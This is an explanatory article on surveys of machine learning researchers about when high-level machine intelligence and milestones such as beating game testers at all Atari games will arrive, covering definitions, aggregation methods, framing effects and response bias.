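# Expert probability estimates for near-term strong AI and for Atari-style game milestones

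## Strong AI, Atari games and probability forecasts: what the questions mean

Forecasters use "strong AI" to mean artificial intelligence that matches or beats people across nearly all cognitive work. No settled method exists for predicting when it will arrive. One approach is to ask the people who build machine learning systems, which are programs that improve at a task through data or practice instead of following hand-written rules. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run a series of these surveys with colleagues since 2016. The surveys ask researchers when machines will do every task better than people, and also when a program will reach narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker, or outscoring professional games testers at every Atari game.

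The small questions, such as the one about Atari, are included partly because people can check the forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast of strong AI, but an Atari forecast can be compared with the recorded date when a program beats the testers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that near-term milestones (their term for specific tasks with a forecast date) would supply "ground-truth evidence" about how reliable individual experts are. Grace (2020) gave the same reason in *Atari early*, a short post on the Atari question. She wrote that results on early tasks help people decide how to treat the same researchers' predictions about human-level science or the end of human labor, but that one or two results would not be enough.

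Skill at forecasting game milestones may not carry over to forecasting strong AI. A researcher might judge the next five years of game-playing programs well, in a field where every paper reports its scores, and still have no special insight into when a machine could replace a surgeon. Bad milestone forecasts are probably more informative than good ones. A good five-year record leaves a forty-year forecast mostly untested, but a researcher who misses by a decade on a task in their own field gives little reason to trust their forecast for all tasks in all fields.

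### Strong AI, HLMI, FAOL and AGI

Philosophers also use "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed machine would have a mind. The forecasts concern only what machines can do, not whether they have minds.

The surveys' term is *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, which Grace and colleagues defined as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ..." This standard is demanding because "every task", read literally, includes plumbing and surgery as well as office work, and machines must beat human workers on cost as well as quality. A system that did all the world's desk work superbly would count as strong AI but would fall short of HLMI if no robot could wire a house, or if running the system cost more than a worker's salary.

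Other surveys used less demanding definitions. Grace and colleagues adapted theirs from an earlier survey in which a machine had to carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. They noted that looser definitions should, other things equal, produce earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reported a 2019 survey whose definition covered machines able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. The word "almost" matters because the last few tasks may take much longer than the rest.

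*Full automation of labor*, or FAOL, is the surveys' other term for the most advanced level of AI. It is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The two definitions seem almost interchangeable because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, while allowing that the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable.

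AGI (*artificial general intelligence*) is the most familiar of these labels, but its definition varies the most. Some forecasters mean a system that passes a particular list of tests, and others mean something close to HLMI, so a date for AGI is hard to interpret without the forecaster's definition.

HLMI and FAOL both concern what is possible, not what people go on to do. The fuller survey text that Grace and colleagues printed includes instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. For the milestones, the surveys define a task more tightly as *feasible* if at least one leading lab, with all the money and staff such labs have, would need under a year to build a system that does it. Respondents should ignore whether any lab would want to. Telephone banking would therefore be feasible if a lab could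 build an operator as good as a human one, even if banks kept their staff because customers or regulators preferred it.

This definition also affects how anyone checks the answer. A working program proves that its task is feasible, but it gives only the latest possible date at which the task became feasible, because a lab may have been able to build the program earlier. The absence of a program is little evidence that the task is infeasible, since perhaps nobody tried.

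### The Atari benchmark

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977. Its games are simple by modern standards. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the joystick and its single button allow 18 actions, and the console has 128 bytes of working memory. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) made the console a test bed for AI by introducing software that lets a program play its games through an emulator. The program receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action, and gets any change in the game's score as its reward.

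Bellemare and colleagues chose Atari to test general competence. A chess program can be excellent at chess and useless at everything else, and its designers can build in what they know about chess. Atari offered several hundred games of very different kinds, all written by outsiders who didn't have any particular algorithm in mind. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their programs on five games and then tested them on fifty more, drawn at random from 123 that met some practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) used a version with 57 games, which became the usual set.

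The milestone in the 2016 survey was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." "All Atari games" could mean the 57 games in the benchmark or the hundreds released for the console. The phrase "professional game testers" comes from how researchers measured human play.

That measurement, the *human baseline*, is a modest standard. For *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a 2015 paper from Google DeepMind, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had a professional games tester practice each game for about two hours, then play around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The tester's average score on each game became the baseline. The tester used the same emulator as the program, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload.

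Raw scores differ wildly between games, so researchers convert them to a common scale on which random joystick movements earn 0% and the tester earns 100%:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{tester} - \text{random}}$$

In the game Frostbite, for example, Wang and colleagues listed about 65 points for random play, 4,335 for the tester and 797 for DeepMind's 2015 program. The program's gain over random play was therefore (797 − 65) / (4,335 − 65), or about 17%, of the tester's gain.

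A score of 100% means matching a competent person who has spent an afternoon with the game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that the human world records for 58 games have a median of roughly 4,400% on the same scale. Part of that gap exists because record holders play for hours. Longer play can also raise programs' scores. Many papers allow 30 minutes per episode, and in easy games where the program never dies, its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. This is a real advantage when the score is compared with a tester's five-minute average. The low bar is not a defect in the forecasts as long as respondents understood that the question was about matching testers rather than champions.

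### What the 2015 program could and could not do

The program that Mnih and colleagues built is called the *deep Q-network*, or DQN. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A neural network (a large adjustable formula, loosely modeled on brain cells) takes in the last four frames of the game and produces one number for each available action. That number, Q, is an estimate of the score to come if the program takes the action now and plays as well as possible afterwards:

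$$Q(s,a) = \text{expected value of } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here *s* is the situation on the screen, *a* is the action, each *r* is the reward at one step, and γ is a discount, set at 0.99, that makes later points count for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes it moves at random, which leads it to try new things. It always moves at random at the start of training, and one time in ten later on. It stores its experience and trains on random samples of it. Each time, it shifts its estimate for an action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted Q of the best next action.

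DeepMind's researchers used the same design and settings for 49 games but trained a new network on each. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of the tester's level, which Mnih and colleagues treated as "human-level", on 29. The survey milestone was stricter because it required a program to *outperform* the testers. According to the background note to a companion question in the survey, DQN did so on 47% of the games.

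The survey question named Frostbite as a game that had caused trouble. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears, birds and cold water, and must get inside before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used the game to show how differently people and DQN learn. DQN had about 924 hours of play on each game, nearly 500 times the tester's practice, and still did badly on this one. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the tester within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. Lake and colleagues suggested that people work out the aim of the game and plan how to reach it, whereas DQN has to build up its responses from the score. Frostbite at least gives points for each floe, so the score rewards progress towards the igloo.

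Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring a labyrinth, offers no such trail. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a later Atari program, lists it among the games where a player may need hundreds of actions before the first positive reward. While every reward is zero, the training data give no reason to prefer one action to another, and random movement is very unlikely to produce the right few hundred actions in a row. Even after a lucky success, the formula above shrinks a reward 300 steps away to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its value at the first move. Wang and colleagues tabulated a score of 0 for DQN and 4,753 for the tester.

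Those figures come from a fairly easy test in which every game begins near its usual starting point, so a program can do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. A harder version starts the program partway through games that a human expert has played. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports that DQN achieved 2.2% of the human score on Frostbite and 0.6% on Montezuma's Revenge in this harder test. By the end of 2015, an improved version of DQN had outscored the human tester on Frostbite in the easier test, but it still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

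### One forecast, two ways of asking

A forecast of this kind gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Plotted by year, these probabilities form a *cumulative probability curve*. The curve can only rise or stay flat, since an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040.

Suppose a respondent gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, a 50% chance within 15 and a 90% chance within 40. She thinks the event is as likely to happen after year 15 as before it, and she leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than 40 years. Reporting that she "predicts" the event in 15 years would omit this uncertainty. If the event happened in year four, she would be surprised, but that wouldn't prove her forecast wrong, because events with a probability just under 10% do happen. A single milestone is therefore a weak test of a forecaster.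 The 2016 survey had thirty-two, which makes it possible to check whether events happen about as often as the probabilities imply.

Survey designers cannot ask for the whole curve, so they ask for three points on it. In the *fixed-probabilities framing* they name the chances, 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent supplies the years. In the *fixed-years framing* they name the years and the respondent supplies the chances. Grace and colleagues usually used 10, 20 and 50 years, and then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. The curve they chose was the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%:

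$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

*F(t)* is the probability that the event has happened within *t* years. The number *k* controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. For the invented respondent, the best fit has *k* near 1.8 and θ near 10.5 years. Because only two numbers can be adjusted, the curve cannot pass exactly through all three of her answers, and it gives about 12%, 49% and 92% where she said 10%, 50% and 90%. The curve's values at 10, 20 and 50 years are roughly the probabilities she ought to give if asked how likely the event is within each of those periods.

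| Framing | Named in the question | Her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 15 and 40 years |
| Fixed years | 10, 20 and 50 years | about 30%, 63% and 96% |

The two rows express the same belief. Someone with a definite curve in mind could use it to answer either question, and Grace and colleagues described the framings as logically equivalent apart from the points they sample. The fitted curve adds an assumption the respondent may not share. A gamma distribution always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the belief that there is a fair chance the event will never happen.

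## Surveys of published machine learning researchers on strong AI

Before 2016, most polls about the arrival of strong AI went to small groups of people already interested in the question. The best known is by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people: participants at two conferences (one on the philosophy and theory of AI, the other on AGI), members of a Greek AI society, and a hundred of the most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) responded. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could carry out most human professions by 2022, and a 50% chance by 2040. People who attend a conference on AGI presumably already take the idea seriously, so the poll is weak evidence about what AI researchers in general believed.

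For the AI Impacts surveys, Grace and colleagues invite researchers who recently published papers at leading machine learning conferences, whether or not they have written about strong AI.

### The surveys from 2016 to 2023

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) responded. The respondents came from 43 countries, and most worked in universities. Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey to about 12 minutes, so only 259 people answered the one on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

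*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a survey that Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, ran with a different team in the autumn of 2019. They contacted 3,030 researchers, drawn from authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and from participants in the 2016 survey, and 524 (17%) responded. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of strong AI by 2060. The definition was looser than in 2016, referring to "almost every task", and should have produced an earlier date, but the date was only one year earlier. Perhaps respondents do not weigh a word like "almost" when they pick a date.

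The AI Impacts surveys draw a fresh sample each time, so a change in the forecast may mean that researchers changed their minds or that new people with different views joined the field. People who answered in both years help separate these explanations. Over three years, the recontacted group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. However, Zhang's team could match only 49 people to their earlier answers, and in a group that small, a few large revisions can shift the combined date by years.

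AI Impacts repeated its survey between June and August 2022. Grace and colleagues invited a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors (another survey team had the other half), and 738 (17%) responded. In October 2023 they expanded the survey to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. They found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and received 2,778 responses (15%). Almost all the questions match those of the earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the HLMI dates are fairly comparable.

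| Survey | Responses (rate) | Answers on HLMI | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 50% date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. The wider population surveyed in 2023 does not explain the shift. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% dates of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not differed by only about three months. Chance is also a poor explanation. Among respondents who named the years themselves, the average 50% answer was about 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years), after trimming the most extreme answers.

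The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys are an obvious possible explanation for the change, though nobody asked respondents why they held their views. Forecasts for strong AI moved far more than those for 32 narrower tasks, which became earlier by an average of one year. Forecasts for 11 of the 32 tasks became later.

Individual forecasts also differ widely from the combined dates. When Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of the individual forecasts behind the average, the curves covered most of the chart, with some people near certainty within a few years and others still near zero after many decades. The 95% band around the 2023 average measures how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion, so it can be narrow even when respondents disagree widely. It is narrower than the 2022 band only because more people answered. Respondents seem only partly aware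 of the spread. Of 671 asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and 10% "a lot".

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, for example, would need another fifteen to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, not far from the 24 years that the direct question produced in 2023.

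This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the projection is crude. It assumes steady progress, although 60% of respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in the area. And nobody knows what share of research areas would have to reach human level before machines could do every task. Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods, and the field might automate all work even if most of its methods failed.

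### From three answers to one date

For each respondent, Grace and colleagues choose the gamma curve that makes the squared gaps between it and the three answers add up to as little as possible. They then take each future year in turn and average the heights of everyone's curves in that year:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here *n* is the number of respondents and $F_i(t)$ is the probability, on respondent *i*'s curve, that HLMI arrives within *t* years. The 10% and 50% dates are the years in which this average reaches 10% and 50%.

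A large advantage of averaging probabilities rather than dates is that the average can include respondents who answer "never". A single such answer makes an average of dates meaningless, but in an average of probabilities it counts as a probability of zero in every year. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100,000,000 years and found that the size of the number made no difference.

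The method also has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose ten researchers give their probability that HLMI will arrive within three years. One is nearly certain and answers 99%. The other nine think the idea absurd and answer 0.1% each. The aggregate is

$$\frac{0.99 + 9 \times 0.001}{10} = 0.0999$$

or almost exactly 10%. Yet the median respondent answered 0.1%, and nobody in the group believes anything close to 10%. A different group, in which all ten people answer 10%, has the same aggregate.

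Both groups would appear in a table as "10% within three years", but if HLMI had not arrived by then, they would be in very different positions. In the divided group, the confident researcher would have been badly wrong, and the other nine would have no reason to change their minds. An outsider who had given all ten an equal chance of being right would now give the confident one about a 1 in 900 chance. In the united group, nobody would have been wrong, because each had given a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive.

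The real respondents fall somewhere between these extremes. When people disagree widely, the average curve usually climbs earlier and levels off later than a typical person's, because a confident minority can bring the 10% date close and a doubtful minority can push the 90% date out by decades. These minorities affect the 50% date less. So "AI researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027" is accurate only for the average, and the typical researcher may have given a different probability. Readers can work out the typical answer from the anonymized responses, which Grace and colleagues have published.

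The gamma curve also complicates the early estimates. About half of the respondents got the fixed-years framing, where the earliest year is ten years ahead. All three of the published 10% dates were less than ten years away at the time of the survey, so these respondents gave no opinion about the period in which the 10% date falls, and their estimates for it come from the fitted curve. For example, if a respondent answers 20%, 40% and 70% for 10, 20 and 40 years, the years Grace and colleagues used for HLMI, the best-fitting gamma curve gives about a 6% chance within four years. The respondent might agree with that figure, or might think HLMI could not happen that soon. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing named a 10% year themselves, and they generally gave earlier dates.

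Some respondents also had trouble with the format. In 2023, 206 of about 2,750 gave probabilities that fell over time, which a cumulative probability cannot do, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Such decisions can shift the results slightly. According to Grace and colleagues, the 50% date from the 2022 survey moved from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning. A one-year error hardly matters for a date 38 years away, but it would matter more for a 10% date four years away.

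### The 10% dates and the passing of 2025

For anyone thinking about the next few years, the 10% dates are the relevant ones. The 10% date was nine years away in 2016, seven in 2022 and four in 2023. (Respondents who got the question about full automation of labor in 2023 gave a 10% date a decade later, 2037.)

The 2023 survey's results are close to what a constant annual chance of HLMI arriving would produce. At a little under 3% a year, the cumulative probability would be about 11% after four years and 50% after 24, so the four-year figure need not reflect a belief that a breakthrough is imminent. Interpolating between the published points on the same assumption gives about 18% by 2030.

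High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had not arrived by the end of 2025, so anyone in the 2016 sample who was confident that it would was wrong. AI systems can do much more than they could in 2016, but HLMI also includes jobs such as wiring a house, which no machine yet does unaided.

The absence of strong AI by 2025 did not refute the aggregate forecast, which had given that outcome a 90% chance. It is only slight evidence for people who thought the forecast's 10% chance of arrival was far too high. A skeptic who put the chance of arrival at 1% in 2016 would have given the actual outcome a probability of 99%, which is 1.1 times the aggregate's 90%. Someone who started out undecided between the two estimates would now favor the skeptic's by about 52 to 48.

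The passing of 2025 should still move the rest of the 2016 forecast a little. The forecast's two published points are a 10% chance of HLMI after 9 years and 50% after 45. Suppose a forecaster fits a single gamma curve through them and, by the end of 2025, learns only that HLMI has not arrived. She would remove the 10% assigned to the years that have passed and scale up the remaining probabilities. Her probability of HLMI by 2061 would fall from 50% to (50 − 10) / 90, or about 44%, and her 50% date would move from 2061 to about 2067.

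The same arithmetic can explain why the 10% date in the table moved from 2025 in 2016 to 2029 in 2022 without researchers losing confidence in an early arrival. If the imaginary forecaster had updated her curve in 2022, six years later, her 10% date would have moved to 2029 or 2030 without any change in her underlying view. Her 50% date would have moved to about 2065. The 2022 respondents gave 2060, so they were if anything slightly more optimistic than the 2016 respondents.

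By 2023, the 10% date had moved up to 2027, although another year without HLMI should have pushed it back to about 2030. This looks like a real change of opinion about the near term, but Grace and colleagues published significance tests for the change between 2022 and 2023 only for the 50% answers.

The same reasoning will soon apply to the 2027 date. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of that year, the outcome will be consistent with the 2023 aggregate, but also with nearly every other plausible forecast. An arrival by then would be far more informative, favoring the 2023 aggregate by ten to one over a skeptic who gave it a 1% chance.

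### Where respondents studied

The largest difference that Grace and colleagues found between groups in 2016 was geographical. The combined forecast of researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had done theirs in North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The location of a first degree is a rough indicator of where someone comes from, and many who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere when surveyed.

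The gap remained after controlling for gender, seniority, citations and the framing of the question. A typical North American graduate's 50% date was still nearly three times as far away as a typical Asian graduate's, with European graduates in between.

In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, according to Grace and colleagues. This gap is not directly comparable to the 44-year gap in 2016, which was between Asia and North America, the most skeptical region. The gap in years would also tend to shrink as all groups predicted earlier dates. Asian graduates expected HLMI significantly sooner than North American graduates in all three surveys.

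Nobody has established why the two groups' dates differ. The difference suggests that the dates depend on something besides technical knowledge, because both groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers. Seniority and citation counts, which should at least roughly track technical knowledge, did not predict the answers in 2016, and Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citations in 2023 either. If expertise helped people foresee when HLMI would arrive, the most experienced researchers might be expected to give earlier or later dates than newcomers, but the two gave much the same spread of dates.

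### Who chose to respond

About five in six of the people invited to the 2023 survey did not respond. The standard objection to the surveys is that respondents may be unrepresentative, because researchers who worry about advanced AI, or think it is close, have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about the future of AI than researchers who find the subject silly. This objection became prominent after the 2023 results appeared in January 2024 and newspapers focused on the answers about human extinction. Scientific American covered the criticism in an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

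Non-response could in principle bias the results enormously. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 on average. The overall average would be 1.5% if every non-respondent would have answered 0%, and 86.5% if every non-respondent would have answered 100%. Both extremes are implausible, but the response rate alone does not exclude them. In a more plausible case, non-respondents would have given half as high a probability as respondents, and the overall average would be about 6%.

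Grace and colleagues tried to keep researchers with a special interest in the subject from being overrepresented. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also paid respondents $50, or gave the same amount to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Payment should bring in people with no special interest in the subject, and offering it in a pilot had raised the response rate substantially. Recipients could still learn more about the topic before deciding whether to respond, because the emails gave some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to the earlier surveys, which had been in the news.

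After the survey, the team used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These differences are sizable, but most of the characteristics had no significant association with answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so correcting for them would change little.

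Region is the exception because it does affect the dates. About 39% of the 2023 respondents who answered on HLMI and whose region is known had studied in Asia. If the true share were 46%, as their lower response rate would imply, a rough calculation suggests that an 11-year difference between regions would bring the combined 50% date forward by less than a year.

Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% had given that much to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues argue that most respondents therefore cannot be people for whom the future of AI is a cause. That seems right, but the same percentages for non-respondents are unknown. If only 2% of non-respondents had thought a great deal about HLMI, enthusiasts would be heavily overrepresented while still making up a small part of the sample.

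Interest also correlated with the answers to at least one question. People who had thought a lot about the risk of human extinction from AI gave it a median probability of 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. The objection is therefore stronger against the extinction figures, which the newspapers had reported, than against the dates for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. By that standard 15% is respectable, but the sample could still be biased, as other large surveys may be. Comparing respondents with non-respondents is a better defense, but it can only rule out large biases connected with the characteristics it measures, as Grace and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2016, when they ran a similar check on about 400 people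 from each group. It cannot show whether, among researchers of the same age, country and citation count, those who respond think differently about AI from those who don't.

Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey method, dated October 31, 2025, that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the surveys were. She acknowledged that the short write-up of the 2022 survey might be partly to blame. Better documentation answers some complaints, such as the suspicion that the organizers had invited their friends. The remaining doubt is about the opinions of people who did not respond. The most direct way to settle it would be to follow up with a random sample of them until nearly all had answered.

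### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. That December, it published a reanalysis of the 2023 data on its blog, with new charts and open-source code. In the *FAQ* in 2025, it promised the 2024 results "soon", but the *FAQ* was still the newest post on the blog in January 2026. The 2024 results would help show whether the thirteen-year drop was a lasting change or a reaction to an eventful year. Without them, the most recent dates in the series are the 2023 respondents' estimates, now three years old.

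Newer surveys of AI researchers have concentrated on other questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns with the technology in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They believe it is the largest survey of the field.

In another survey, which made the news in early November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is an opinion about policy and cannot be used as a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. A researcher might want a slowdown because she expects HLMI within a few years, or because she thinks existing systems are already dangerous enough.

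## Experiments on question wording

The 2023 survey's 50% date for HLMI, 2047, averages the forecasts of two groups of researchers who answered differently worded questions. One group's forecast reached 50% in about 2040 and the other's in about 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held similar views beforehand, and the gap between their forecasts measures the effect of the wording.

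### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In 2023, half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Each person saw only one framing throughout the survey, so the gap does not show that any individual researcher holds inconsistent views.

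Framing does not explain the thirteen-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both surveys used both framings, and even the 2023 fixed-years group's date of 2057 is earlier than the combined 2022 date of 2060.

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date on the question's framing, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and region. The coefficient on the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.34 (p = 0.044). Since e^(−0.34) is about 0.71, respondents in that framing gave dates about 29% closer than otherwise similar respondents. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from a 1% to a 49% reduction.

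The effect is clearer in the raw answers. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which gives fuller results than the paper, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. AI Impacts had seen a similar effect when it tested questions on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, so the effect is not limited to experts.

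AI Impacts also wrote that the fixed-years framing always led to later forecasts for HLMI and the occupations. The pattern is less consistent in its medians for the 32 narrower tasks. For 15 of them, including the all-Atari milestone, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date ten years away. If the framings made no difference, the fixed-years group should have given those tasks about a 50% chance within ten years. That group's medians for the 15 tasks ranged from 20% to 65%, but the middle one was exactly 50%.

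The groups disagreed more about near-certainty. For six tasks, including folding laundry and telephone banking, the fixed-probabilities group thought ten years was enough for a 90% chance, while the fixed-years group put the chance within ten years at 40% to 70%. This suggests that people who supply probabilities are less willing to approach 100%, which flattens their curves. The medians are rough because some tasks had as few as 24 respondents across both framings. Also, 50% is a natural answer for someone who has no idea.

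### Averaging the two framings

The combined forecast weights the two framings equally. Grace and colleagues explained in the paper on the 2016 survey that there was "no clear guidance" on which framing is more accurate, and they still didn't know in 2023.

Equal weighting is a reasonable convention, but it does not correct for the bias. Averaging would cancel the errors only if one framing made estimates too early by about as much as the other made them too late, and nobody has shown that. The best forecast could be close to either group's date, or outside the range between them.

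A small model shows how much the weights matter. Suppose each group's forecast amounts to a constant annual chance of HLMI, with 50% dates 34 and 17 years away, and let *w* be the weight on the fixed-years group. The combined 50% date is the *t* that satisfies

$$w \cdot 2^{-t/34} + (1-w)\cdot 2^{-t/17} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the left side is the probability that HLMI has not arrived after *t* years. Equal weights give 23.6 years, or 2047, which matches the published date. Weighting fixed years three to one gives 2051, and weighting fixed probabilities three to one gives 2043.

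Comparisons with other surveys need more care, because earlier polls on HLMI used fixed probabilities. The comparable 2016 figure is the median of 2057 from the half of the sample given fixed probabilities, not the combined date of 2061. Grace and colleagues used the 2057 figure in the 2018 journal version of their paper to compare their respondents with those in a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh. Walsh's survey had medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

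### The years in the questionnaires

Published accounts disagree about which years the fixed-years questions used. The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues and its journal version both list 10, 25 and 50 years. However, AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* lists 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for the occupations and full automation of labor (FAOL). The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* matches the printout. In 2023, Grace and colleagues explained that the 40 was included in the HLMI question by mistake and that they kept it for consistency.

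The questionnaires are more reliable because they show what respondents saw. Refitting the published HLMI answers with the years in the 2017 paper would place the second and third answers 25% too far into the future and make most of the fitted 50% dates too late.

All of these lists start at ten years, so for half of the sample, any probability for the next few years depends on which curve is fitted to the answers. The answers themselves only limit that probability to between zero and the respondent's ten-year answer.

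The respondent in the earlier example gives HLMI a 20%, 40% and 70% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The gamma curve puts her four-year probability at 6%, while a log-normal curve, another common choice for waiting times, puts it at about 3.5%. If she thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years, the probability is 8%, and if she thinks it can't arrive in the next five years, the probability is zero. Her three answers are consistent with either belief. The fixed-probabilities group's curves are also guesswork before the year by which a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance.

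The combined 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, but the typical respondent thought it less likely. The median respondent given fixed probabilities put the 10% date 15 years away, and the median respondent given fixed years gave HLMI a 1% chance within ten years. A minority with much higher near-term probabilities must have pulled the average up.

### Every task and every occupation

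In the surveys' second, larger experiment, most respondents forecast HLMI, which is about tasks, but a random subset forecast FAOL, which is about occupations.

| Survey | Answers on FAOL | 10% chance of FAOL by | Gap after HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap after HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 97 | 2036 | 11 years | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 202 | 2050 | 21 years | 2164 | 104 years |
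| 2023 | 774 | 2037 | 10 years | 2116 | 69 years |

Experts forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although FAOL should come no later than HLMI if jobs are bundles of tasks. The difference also affects near-term probabilities. If the annual chance of FAOL is constant until the date by which experts gave it a 10% chance, the 2023 forecast implies about a 5% chance of FAOL by 2030, compared with about 18% for HLMI.

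In 2016, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference. Among respondents who named years instead, the 50% dates were 40 years away for HLMI and 90 for FAOL, which seems a much smaller difference.

The 50% dates for FAOL deserve less weight than those for HLMI. Fewer people answered the FAOL questions, and the fixed-years version stopped at 50 years, by which time the median respondent in 2016 gave FAOL only a 3% chance. Such a respondent's 50% date is extrapolated far beyond her last answer, and the fitted gamma curve gives a date even if she thinks full automation is impossible. This may partly explain why the combined date moved 26 years later in 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023. Grace and colleagues found the 48-year drop statistically significant (p = 0.0052), but they tested only the fixed-probabilities group.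 The dates also varied by region in 2016, from 104 years away for people with undergraduate degrees from Asia to 169 for those with degrees from North America.

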